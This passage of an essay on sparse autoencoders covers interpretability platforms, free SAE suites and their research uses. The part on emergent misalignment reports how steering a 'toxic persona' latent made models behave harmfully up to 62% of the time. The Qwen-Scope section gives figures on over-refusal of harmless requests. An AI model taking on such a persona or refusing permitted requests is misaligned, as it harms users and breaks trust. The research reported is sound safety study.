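| 2025 | Open-source platform | Lin thanked the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Speed up interpretability research |
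| 2026 | Host for many methods | Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund and others | Let anyone use new research straight away |

The $2,500 Manifund grant came from Austin Chen, who had money to distribute on the site. On Neuronpedia's funding requests page, Chen praised the quality of Neuronpedia's website but was unsure whether the game would help AI safety. Another commenter enjoyed the game but saw no safety benefit in naming neurons.

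By 9 February 2024 the earlier grants had run out and Lin was paying the bills. The new funding request presented SAEs as an unprecedented way to break models into meaningful parts, and compared the platform to the shared databases that biologists use for genes and proteins. Its targets were for Lin to publish a technical note by July with three examples of research the platform had sped up, and another by October with three more.

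Neuronpedia's *Decode*, a later donation page, is about interpretability in general. It mentions SAEs only in the name of SAELens, which it also raises money for. The page argues that if Neuronpedia raised the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI by even 0.01%, it could be expected to save a great many lives. This case for funding would still hold if any single method failed, but it is much harder to check. Nobody can measure so small a change, whereas a donor in 2024 could have counted the promised case studies.

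The funders may also influence what the site promotes. Lin didn't name Anthropic among the main contributors in March 2025, but by autumn 2026 the home page listed it as a supporter. Anthropic had produced three of the four featured methods that don't rely on SAEs, and members of its fellowship programme had produced the fourth. The funding may have encouraged Neuronpedia to feature Anthropic's work, or Anthropic may have started supporting a platform it already found useful. It would help to know when the funding began and whether other groups with promising methods found it harder to get onto the site.

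### Weights and platforms

Once Google DeepMind had uploaded the weights of Gemma Scope 2, the team could move on to other research. People can use the weights without the team's help, but they can't turn them into a different kind of tool. The weights' value therefore depends on whether people want to study Gemma 3 with SAEs or transcoders.

Neuronpedia can change much more easily than a suite of SAEs can. Its steering page accepts a direction from any source, including an SAE or a linear probe. In August 2026 the team introduced interp-engine, general software for running the models on the site. The platform also has monthly bills, and its maintainers have to keep persuading funders that it is worth supporting. They therefore have less reason than the builders of a suite to defend one method, and more reason to look for the next one.

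Neuronpedia's history is evidence against the idea that past investment keeps people attached to a method. Lin closed the game after putting months of work into it. While looking for funding in 2024, Lin asked people to say bluntly which features weren't useful so that the team could scrap them. After the setbacks of 2025, the platform added alternatives to SAEs, which someone trying to justify past work on SAEs probably wouldn't have done.

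It's harder to rule out that Lin was looking for uses for the platform because it already existed. When the game proved less useful than Lin had hoped, Lin kept the website and used it for something else, which is close to repurposing. The later move beyond SAEs is a weaker example because Lin had wanted a general interpretability platform since 2023. Lin also asked researchers how to make the site more useful to them, which is sensible for a service with few users but is also what one would expect from someone who has built a platform and needs a reason to keep it running.

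Usage figures would help show whether Neuronpedia meets a real need or its staff are looking for uses for it. Researchers regularly asking it to host new methods, contributing code and coming back to use the results would suggest a real need. Staff doing most of the work, with few people using the new tools after launch, would suggest the opposite. In March 2025, Lin expected the team to still do most of the work on collaborations in the near term, while outsiders learned the code. Neuronpedia's public pages give the size of its collection but not how many people use each method.

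## How free tools shape what researchers choose to study

A researcher may start using SAEs because a course teaches them and the weights are free, before reading any of the release papers that suggest uses for them. The researcher could go from a first lesson to a finished paper without ever comparing SAEs with another method.

### From a course to a paper

A newcomer may well start with ARENA. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* describes doing so when unsure what to study first. Callum McDougall, who later did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2, wrote the course's SAE exercises. McDougall also made them available outside the course as *sae-exercises-mats*, after conversations with Nanda and others at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* presents a later, larger version.

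ARENA's exercises start from published research. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writers pick something concrete, reproduce it, and turn the result into exercises. This keeps the course close to real research but means students learn what was popular a year or two earlier.

ARENA had no exercises devoted to linear probes until an update in early 2026, which *New ARENA material* describes. For almost a year after Smith and colleagues reported that probes had outperformed their SAEs, students had a long set of exercises on SAEs but none devoted to probes. Probes now come before SAEs in the course. The update also split the SAE material into two sets and added a chapter on alignment that mostly uses other methods, so the default range of methods students learn is broader than it was.

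The next step is to get some weights. The sample code on Google's page for the Gemma 3 4B SAEs selects a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at the sparsest setting, but further down the page Google recommends larger dictionaries and medium sparsity for most tasks. Anyone who copies the example unchanged gets the smaller, sparser dictionary without having deliberately chosen it.

A suite can also influence which layers people study. For most work, Google DeepMind recommends the four depths where Gemma Scope 2 has the widest choice of SAEs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) analyses three Gemma 3 models at those depths. Using the recommended layers is convenient and may do no harm, but they will become much better understood than their neighbours, whether or not anything special happens there.

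A newcomer can look up latents on Neuronpedia. For instance, the page for latent 2024 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a GPT-4o mini label describing mentions of "course" in education. The site also has examples and steering tools, so a newcomer may get a first result in an afternoon. By contrast, to train a probe they would first need labelled texts, and the result would be only a score.

By the time the newcomer writes a paper, the method, the model and often the layer are settled. The last step, if it happens at all, is to test a baseline such as a probe or a prompt. If the baseline performs better, the newcomer has a reason to drop a project that may already have taken months. Because the download is free, that time is easy to overlook. The choice would be easier at the start, when the test might take a few days.

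### A paper built on Gemma Scope 2

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, independent researcher Chopra (2026) used an existing suite of interpretability tools to study what changes inside a model when it is trained further on one task. Chopra trained four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools.

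The activations barely changed direction at the three layers Chopra examined, where their cosine similarity with the original activations stayed at 0.96 or above. The SAE latents changed much more, and their similarity fell to 0.557 in layer 22 of the copy trained on sentences. Chopra then found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. Chopra took labels for these latents from Neuronpedia and used another language model to sort the labels into categories.

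Some of the results rest on very few latents. Code was the largest category at layer 22 for the sentence task, with four of the ten latents that switched (40%), although the task had nothing to do with programming. Chopra also concluded that safety training mostly affects early layers, because 30 latents switched at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But Chopra looked up ten latents for each direction that stood out, so this conclusion rests on three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

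The main result also needed a simpler comparison, because Chopra compared the latents only with the raw activations. Subtracting the average activation might have revealed much of the hidden change without an SAE. For example, suppose activations have a large part that stays the same, and training changes one from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 100/101, or about 0.99, but without the constant 10 it would be 0.

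Still, SAEs suit the question fairly well because nobody knows in advance what the extra training will change. The suite made the study affordable for someone working alone, but it also limited it. Chopra acknowledges that the findings may not apply to other models and that the method depends on the quality and coverage of the available SAEs.

### When SAEs stood for the whole field

Potts has described a more extreme default, saying that people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. Potts often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only approach and were baffled by the suggestion that another tool might suit their problem better.

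The free suites can't have started this fashion, because it began more than two months before Gemma Scope came out. Potts traces it to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly let the public use. The model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had increased the activation of one latent in an SAE that nobody outside the company could download.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the large number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If so, the interest predated Gemma Scope, which may have prolonged the fashion by making it easier to join.

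Garriga-Alonso's worry is the opposite of Potts's worry about junior researchers. People now say that SAEs don't work and imply that Garriga-Alonso should study something else. Garriga-Alonso calls this an overcorrection, but concedes that SAEs account for only about 80% of the variation in activations and that many latents make no sense, though a good portion do. Researchers who trace circuits can also add an "error node" for whatever the SAE missed. If that node matters a lot, they know the SAE has left out something important.

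SAEs did not help Garriga-Alonso's own research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand, so the essay isn't a defence of a favourite tool. But it is mainly a case for inventing better SAEs, for example by using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active. It offers little reason to find new tasks for Gemma Scope. A researcher convinced by the essay would train new SAEs and might need the public ones only for comparison.

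If Garriga-Alonso and Potts are right that opinion swung too far, many people took up SAEs because others did, then dropped them for the same reason. A newcomer who skips SAEs in 2026 because they are out of fashion is also following others rather than comparing methods.

### What usage figures can show

There is little public data on whether researchers abandoned the suites. Nobody seems to have published monthly citation counts for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which would be the obvious way to compare the periods before and after March 2025. Downloads are also hard to track because Hugging Face doesn't count them for every repository. For example, it has no count for Liu and Han's *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* (2026), an alternative to SAEs.

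Hugging Face users can also "like" a page. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, which holds SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, had 6 likes in November 2024, 11 in early March 2025 and 14 in September 2025. It gained five likes in the roughly four months before Smith and colleagues' announcement and three in the six months after. These numbers are far too small to be evidence of falling interest, though they are consistent with it. People can also load the weights through SAELens without visiting the page.

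Papers from 2026 show at least that some researchers still study old models:

- *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), from March, includes Gemma 2 9B among three models.
- *HalluSAE* (2026), from April, uses the first Gemma Scope to detect hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B.
- *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), from July, takes its SAEs from Neuronpedia. Its models include GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, and Gemma 2.
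- *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from October, trains SAEs from the first Gemma Scope further to recognise text written by AI.
- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from November, tests SAEs from all four large suites, including some for Gemma 2 2B.

*Behavioral Compositionality* also includes GPT-2 Small, along with newer models. Chopra's paper and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) use Gemma 3 but neither Gemma 2 nor GPT-2 Small. Six of the eight papers therefore use at least one of the older models. The eight are examples, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the share for the whole field.

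Researchers may have good reasons to use an old model or a popular suite. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses public SAEs and labels because it audits the tools people use. *Massive Activations* needs released SAEs because it tests how well they work. Both would count as "papers using Gemma Scope 2", but neither shows that anyone has found a good application for it.

The text detector shows how a release can make some uses easier than others. Its builders kept Gemma Scope's values for 11 of the 14 training settings they list. But before the release, Google had folded a scaling constant into the weights so that people could apply the SAEs directly to raw activations. This made further training harder, because the detector's builders didn't know the constant and had to estimate it from their own data.

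Even complete citation and download figures would not show what researchers would have studied if Gemma Scope had not existed. Citations include criticism, and AxBench cites Gemma Scope because it tested the suite. Citations could also rise while the suite's share of the field falls, because more people work on interpretability. Downloads would include automated ones and those by people who try an SAE only once.

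### The streetlight effect

Economists have tested more directly whether an easy option can keep people from finding a better one. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) is named after the parable of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In the paper's model, people choose projects, see everyone's results, and then choose again. Several people can pick the same project and each receive its full value. One example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average.

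If nobody knows anything, the five people try different projects, and there is a 67% chance that at least one is worth 15. Everyone can then switch to the best project. Each person can expect 3.6 in the first round and about 11.0 in the second, or 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who explores first gives up 2.4 on average in the first round and gains only 0.2 × (15 − 6) = 1.8 in the second. Everyone therefore chooses the known project and gets 12 instead of 14.6. If all five had explored the unknown projects anyway, they could have expected about 14.9 each, so the information itself does no harm. They end up with less because each explorer takes the first-round loss alone, while everyone benefits from what the explorer finds.

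Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in December 2024 with 180 students, who searched for gems online in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz, a more valuable ruby or a still more valuable diamond. In some rounds everyone could see one of the gems from the start.

| Gem revealed | Unknown mountains explored | Chance of finding a diamond, if there was one |
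|---|---|---|
| Topaz | No significant change | No significant change |
| Ruby | Down 39 percentage points | Down 56 percentage points |
| Ruby, with at most three people paid per mountain | Down 20 points | Down 24 points, with weak statistical support |
| Ruby, with only the first person paid | No change | No change |

When everyone could share a mountain's full value, groups that saw a ruby also earned about 5% less than groups that saw nothing. Earnings fell much less than discoveries did because the ruby was still a decent prize.

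The paper then looks for the same pattern in research on 5,519 diseases. Scientists linked Tangier disease to a moderately promising gene in 1982 and didn't find the real cause until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found its cause in 1991. Across the full set, diseases with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than those with only weak leads. The abstract gives a larger figure, 16 points.

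Diseases differ in many ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of early leads. Scientists tend to start with genes that laboratory mice share, because these are cheaper to study, and the team used this tendency to estimate an effect of 60 points. But the comparison group included diseases for which scientists had made the breakthrough by 2000, so the figure is a poor measure of how much a mediocre lead narrows later research.

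Free SAEs are more like the mice than the mediocre genes, because a suite makes some projects cheaper without revealing how valuable they will be. Genes shared with mice appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier than others and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. Free weights probably have a similar effect on which language models and methods researchers study first. The size of the effect could be very different, since training a probe costs much less than most genetics experiments.

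Competition may also encourage researchers to repurpose SAEs instead of pushing them towards other methods. In the game, people who expected a crowd at one mountain had to try another, but researchers who find a topic crowded can propose a new task for the same SAEs, which still counts as original work.

The game also suggests that bad news discourages exploration less than mediocre news does. Revealing a topaz didn't stop people from exploring, so researchers who concluded in 2025 that SAEs were useless should have found it fairly easy to move on to other methods. Those who thought SAEs were fairly good at some things had more reason to keep using them, especially with the weights already downloaded.

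### What happened with shared datasets

Machine learning researchers have long gathered around free resources. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Its first analysis covered 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, such as face recognition and image generation.

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers in an area use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose an area has five datasets that researchers use 12, 3, 3, 1 and 1 times. The average difference between two datasets is 4.8 uses, and dividing that by 8, twice the average number of uses, gives a coefficient of 0.60. The median across research areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the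 coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

Researchers also often borrowed datasets from other tasks. In more than half of the areas, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset made for that purpose. Researchers had alternatives, since most areas had created more datasets than they had imported. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

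The pattern resembles the use of SAE suites in some ways. In both cases, large institutions pay for an expensive resource, others use it because it is free and well known, and some apply it to tasks its makers didn't have in mind. Koch and colleagues also point out that some concentration is healthy, since researchers need common datasets to compare results. SAE researchers need common latents for a similar reason.

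Researchers can do without a suite of SAEs like Gemma Scope more easily than an image-recognition team could have done without ImageNet, the field's most famous dataset. Reviewers expect results on a standard dataset, and they may suspect that a paper on a new method left them out because they were poor. A paper on detecting harmful requests can be credible without using an SAE.

Language research was a partial exception. In half of its areas, researchers borrowed datasets less than 27.4% of the time, and concentration rose more slowly or not at all, depending on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to make, though they did not test this. If they are right, ways to train SAEs with less compute would make researchers who want to use SAEs less dependent on the large suites, but would have less effect on newcomers who have never tried anything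 else.

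## Whether the new uses depended on the shared tools

If the free suites led researchers to look for new uses, most of those uses should have appeared after the suites came out and should rely on the suites' weights. Both are fairly easy to check. Judging whether a new use is any good is harder, because it requires comparing it with a rival method, and people who propose new uses don't always do that.

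### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues made the main argument for using SAEs for different tasks. They published the first version in June 2025, three months after Smith and colleagues stepped back from SAE research, and a revised one at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They divide tasks by whether the user knows the relevant concept at the start. Someone who wants to find texts about dogs or make a chatbot flatter people less already knows the concept. Someone who asks what makes people click on a headline is still trying to find it. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, which a researcher can understand without knowing that it attracts readers.

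The tests that SAEs lost in early 2025 all concerned known concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. An SAE's reconstruction can't hold more information about a text than the activations it came from, so a classifier that uses latents starts at a disadvantage. Steering has to compete with prompting, and companies train their models to follow prompts. However, a classifier with few training examples can do better with less information if that information is better organised, and Smith and colleagues had hoped SAEs would provide that organisation.

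When researchers don't know which concept they are looking for, an SAE can give them a list of candidates. They can automatically check thousands of fairly specific latents to see which ones predict clicks on headlines, or which are active while a model adds numbers. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the concept before training it. Peng and colleagues add that errors do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that surprise affects clicks. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. I think this is the best part of the argument, because it explains how an unreliable tool can still be useful.

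Peng and colleagues also discuss two possible objections. One accepts the distinction but holds that the most important problems, such as controlling language models, involve known concepts. They reply that many important questions in several fields involve unknown ones. The other objection is that the distinction is too neat, since SAEs may yet do well with known concepts. They largely concede this, and their paper's title changed in the same direction. The original title, as cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". Peng and colleagues dropped the quoted phrase for the conference.

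Potts is more critical of narrowing a claim in this way, writing in a rap about interpretability posted in June 2026 that supporters of sparse methods "scale back the claim" and "change the frame". Potts was mainly criticizing Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn, but the criticism could also apply to Peng and colleagues. Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is reasonable as long as the narrower claim can still turn out to be wrong.

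Potts also argues, more specifically, that SAEs are not as good for open-ended discovery as people say. A dictionary has a fixed size, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important concepts in a model. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE failed to learn it without training another SAE. Researchers can therefore find good answers in a list of latents, but they can't be sure there isn't a better one.

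The new uses include cases where SAEs beat simpler methods when the user already had a concept, and cases where simpler methods matched SAEs at finding new ones. If either kind were common, it would cast doubt on the distinction between known and unknown concepts.

### Finding hypotheses in text

The best evidence for SAEs as a tool of discovery comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by the same five people who wrote the position paper. They trained a small SAE on text embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text, instead of on a language model's activations. OpenAI's embedding model produced 1,536 numbers for each headline, review or speech. The team used a form of regression that discards most variables to pick the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks. GPT-4o then described what the texts activating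 each chosen latent had in common, and each description became a hypothesis.

A description may not match its latent, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much a mismatch can cost. Let $Z$ record whether the latent is active on a text and $\hat{Z}$ whether the text fits the description. For each of them, $S$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts that have the property and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

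$$S(\hat{Z}) \;\geq\; S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is how often the latent is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the latent is active. Suppose that headlines that activate a latent beat their rivals 20 percentage points more often than other headlines do, and that the latent and its description each apply to 10% of headlines. If precision and recall are both 95%, $\delta$ is about 0.06, and headlines that fit the description must have an advantage of at least 14 points. If both are 80%, $\delta$ is about 0.22, and the formula no longer guarantees any advantage, so a predictive latent can still produce a useless hypothesis if its description is too vague.

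*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tested the method on pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tried on its readers, on restaurant reviews, and on speeches from the US Congress. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. Of the 60 SAE hypotheses, 45 still helped to predict the outcome on new texts after the other 19 for the same dataset were taken into account, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three rival methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. One rival predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but one of its best hypotheses was that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal, which nearly restates the rating.

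The SAE hypotheses also added to work by experts. A well-known study of Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Counting those phrases identified a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 SAE hypotheses raised it to 0.74. The phrase list includes "oil companies", but readers can't tell from that phrase whether Democrats were for or against them, while the SAE hypothesis was that Democrats criticised the oil industry.

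The comparison gave the SAE method more data on the larger datasets. Two of the rivals have a language model read every training text, so the team gave them at most 20,000 speeches to keep costs down, while the SAE method used 114,000. But every method had the full set of headlines, and the SAE method still produced 15 successful hypotheses from them, compared with five for the best rival.

None of this needed a public suite. The dictionaries had only about a thousand latents because each covered a single kind of text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that the whole process for the speeches, including training on one graphics card, took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 in language model fees. The study came out in February 2025, a month before Google DeepMind's announcement, so it can't have been a response to it.

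Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds a way to account for other variables when choosing latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses Gemma Scope, applies the idea to the habits that distinguish AI writing. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a framework for social scientists and notes that it would also work with SAEs trained from scratch. Public weights made some of this work easier, but researchers who only want hypotheses about one collection of texts can manage without them.

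### Private tools at Anthropic and OpenAI

The other main example in the position paper is a study that Anthropic published in March 2025 on how one of its Claude models reaches particular answers. Anthropic used its own private transcoders. Peng and colleagues summarise one case, in which the model was writing a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was already active, so the model seemed to have planned the end of the second line before starting it. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent stood for an answer ending in 5 and another for the sum of a number near 40 and one near 50, and together they gave 95.

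Anthropic confirmed the planning result by intervening on the model. That supports the explanation but doesn't show whether a simpler method could have found it. A linear probe could probably have tested for planned rhymes, but only after someone thought to look for them, which is Peng and colleagues' point.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations, a problem known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI looked for SAE latents that could push an ordinary model towards the same behaviour. The most effective, latent 10, was most active in OpenAI's training data on quotations from morally dubious characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that try to change the character the model is playing, and OpenAI called it the "toxic persona" latent. Nobody had specified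 this concept in advance, so the study fits the case for discovery well, but OpenAI used its own SAEs and its own training data to interpret them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four models whose public weights made the study possible outside OpenAI. Harmful training strengthened latents related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened some related to safety. Steering with a single latent could make a normal model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the likely source of these latents and found many stories about villains and domination.

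These cases don't entirely rule out sunk cost as a motive. Anthropic and OpenAI had paid for their own SAEs and transcoders, and a company can look for new uses for a private tool just as easily as for a public one. But Google's spending on Gemma Scope gave neither company a reason to look for new uses.

### Google DeepMind's researchers find a use

Smith and colleagues found their SAEs useful for only one task, catching flaws in their own data. Besides the stray brackets, they noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

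Yet Kantamneni's team had found similar flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large amount of general text and reading the highest-scoring passages. In this case, a simpler method did about as well at finding an unknown concept, which suggests that SAEs have less of an advantage when the researcher already knows which two things to compare. This doesn't refute Peng and colleagues, since the probe needed two labelled collections and an SAE can also search unlabelled text.

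Smith and colleagues described their choice of tasks for SAEs by saying "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". This is a direct admission that they started from the tool, although it came from people who were publishing their failures. They warned that a single success or failure might reflect a lucky or unlucky choice of task, and that even several successes might not justify the cost of the method. They also noticed that an SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under investigation. If the question is about the data, researchers can use any model that has a good SAE.

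Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a set of tools on that idea. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both signed the March post, supervised the work. The team fed each document to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each SAE latent reached anywhere in the text. The SAE came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the team could reuse existing labels for 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. This produced a long list of tags for each document, which people can count, compare or filter.

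Jiang and colleagues used these tags to compare answers from different chatbots. They found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than any of nine other leading models, by about 20 percentage points. As a baseline, they had a language model make the same comparisons, and it found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much. An earlier account, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that comparing three chatbots with their rivals took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 million without it. Much of the saving comes from reusing each document's tags across comparisons. The token counts don't include what Goodfire spent on training.

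The SAE method also found odd combinations more reliably than a language model did. The team hid ten artificial texts, including some in Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 real ones, and the SAE method found the pattern. A language model given the same texts in ten different orders found the hidden patterns only some of the time. In the data used to train the chatbot Tulu-3, the SAE method linked maths prompts to the phrase "I hope it is correct", a link that the language model baseline had missed. The team then confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase to its answers, sometimes even to programming questions.

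Another task doesn't fit the division between known and unknown concepts. A user described a property, such as a hedging tone, and the system had to find texts that had it. Although the concept was known, Jiang and colleagues found that the SAE generally matched or beat the alternatives. When asked for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. The SAE worked best on text similar to the chats it was trained on, and combining it with the strongest baseline improved the results further. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* also describes an attempt to group tweets by sentiment and emotion, in which neither the SAE nor ordinary embeddings came close to the correct groups.

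This toolkit is the clearest case of a new use that depended on shared tools. Goodfire had already done the training and most of the labelling, and repeating that work for a 70-billion-parameter model would have been a much bigger project. Smith and Nanda had helped to build Gemma Scope, but the team chose another company's SAE, which makes it less likely that they were trying to justify their own past spending.

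SAE weights also stay useful for longer when researchers use them to read data. Researchers need an SAE for a specific model to study its internal workings, but they can study its output with another model and SAE from a year or two earlier, as long as the older model represents the text's meaning well enough.

### What the Qwen Team did with its own suite

The Qwen Team trained a new suite of SAEs for Qwen-Scope when the negative results were already well known, so free downloads of existing SAEs can't explain the project. *Qwen-Scope* presents SAEs as tools for developing language models and describes several ways to use them. Some of its experiments have baselines, but none compares an SAE with a linear probe or a prompt.

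The paper gives two examples of steering. In one, a model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese, and suppressing a latent for Chinese text fixed the answer. In the other, steering with a latent for classical Chinese gave a modern story an old-fashioned literary style. The paper doesn't report how often this works or whether prompting the model for English or a classical style would have worked as well.

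#### Finding redundant benchmarks

A more original idea is to use latents to find benchmarks that contain many similar questions. Testing dozens of models on every benchmark is expensive, and a small sample of questions often ranks the models in the same order as the full set. The *Qwen-Scope* measure tries to predict when this will happen without testing any models. It runs one model over the questions and records which latents are active at the end of each. If a benchmark has $N$ questions that activate $F$ different latents between them, and $c_n$ is the average share of those latents that appears in a random sample of $n$ questions, its redundancy is

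$$\hat{R} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{F}$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions that all activate the same two latents. Any one question activates both, so each $c_n$ is 1 and the redundancy is 3/2 = 1.5. If each question activates two latents of its own, the values of $c_n$ are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the redundancy is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with how well small samples ranked 26 versions of a model. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the benchmarks in the same order. Benchmark size could explain some of the agreement, because larger benchmarks tend to score higher on both measures. The Qwen Team gives counterexamples, such as GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems but is more redundant than a general knowledge test with 3,000 questions. But the paper doesn't report how well size alone,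 or a simple count of different words, would have predicted the ranking.

The Qwen Team also measured how much benchmarks overlap in the latents they activate. MATH, a harder maths test than GSM8K, activates 63% of GSM8K's latents, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The team concludes that someone who already uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That seems too confident, because MATH misses more than a third of GSM8K's latents. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap correlated at 0.68 with how similarly models scored on them, and at 0.76 after adjusting for the models' general ability.

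#### Detecting toxic text

Toxicity is a known concept, and SAEs had lost to linear probes at detecting known concepts. The Qwen Team took 4,000 labelled texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and looked for latents that were active on many toxic texts and few clean ones. The team chose a handful of these latents and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active anywhere in it. In English, this method had an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer of each of two models. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts caught, and a perfect score is 1.

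*Qwen-Scope* makes a good case that the rule is simple. Anyone can see which latent caused a warning and on which word. The rule also kept about 99% of its performance with 90% less labelled data. Latents chosen in English worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

The paper describes this as a reason not to train a separate classifier, but it doesn't report how well one would have scored. Training a linear probe on the same labels would take very little time, and after Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 comparisons, it would be surprising if the probe did worse. An F1 of 0.90 may be good enough for someone who values a clear reason for each warning, but it isn't evidence that SAEs now perform as well as probes.

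#### Choosing what to train on

The Qwen Team also used latents to find gaps in safety training data. It looked for latents related to safety that none of the existing examples activated, had a language model write prompts about them, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended latent. It compared the results with those from the same number of synthetic safety examples written without this guidance:

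| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 unguided | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 guided by latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With guidance, 8,000 examples came close to the overall accuracy of 120,000 real ones. But the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests got through than with unguided examples. This could be a good tradeoff for a chatbot that refuses too much, though *Qwen-Scope* calls it simply an improvement in safety. A stronger baseline would have been to ask a language model to read the existing examples and suggest what was missing.

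#### Changing how a model trains

Some Qwen models occasionally switch language in the middle of an answer. To reduce this, the Qwen Team added a penalty during training whenever a latent for the unwanted language became too active. In the smallest model, unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for the better of two other training methods. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and both other methods reduced it to 0.70%. Scores on general tests rose in some cases and fell in others.

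Chinese is a known concept, so these successes are evidence against the stricter claim in Peng and colleagues' original title. They don't yet show that SAEs work better than simpler directions. The penalty needs a direction that represents Chinese, which could also be found by taking the difference between the average activations on Chinese and other text. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare the SAE with this simpler method.

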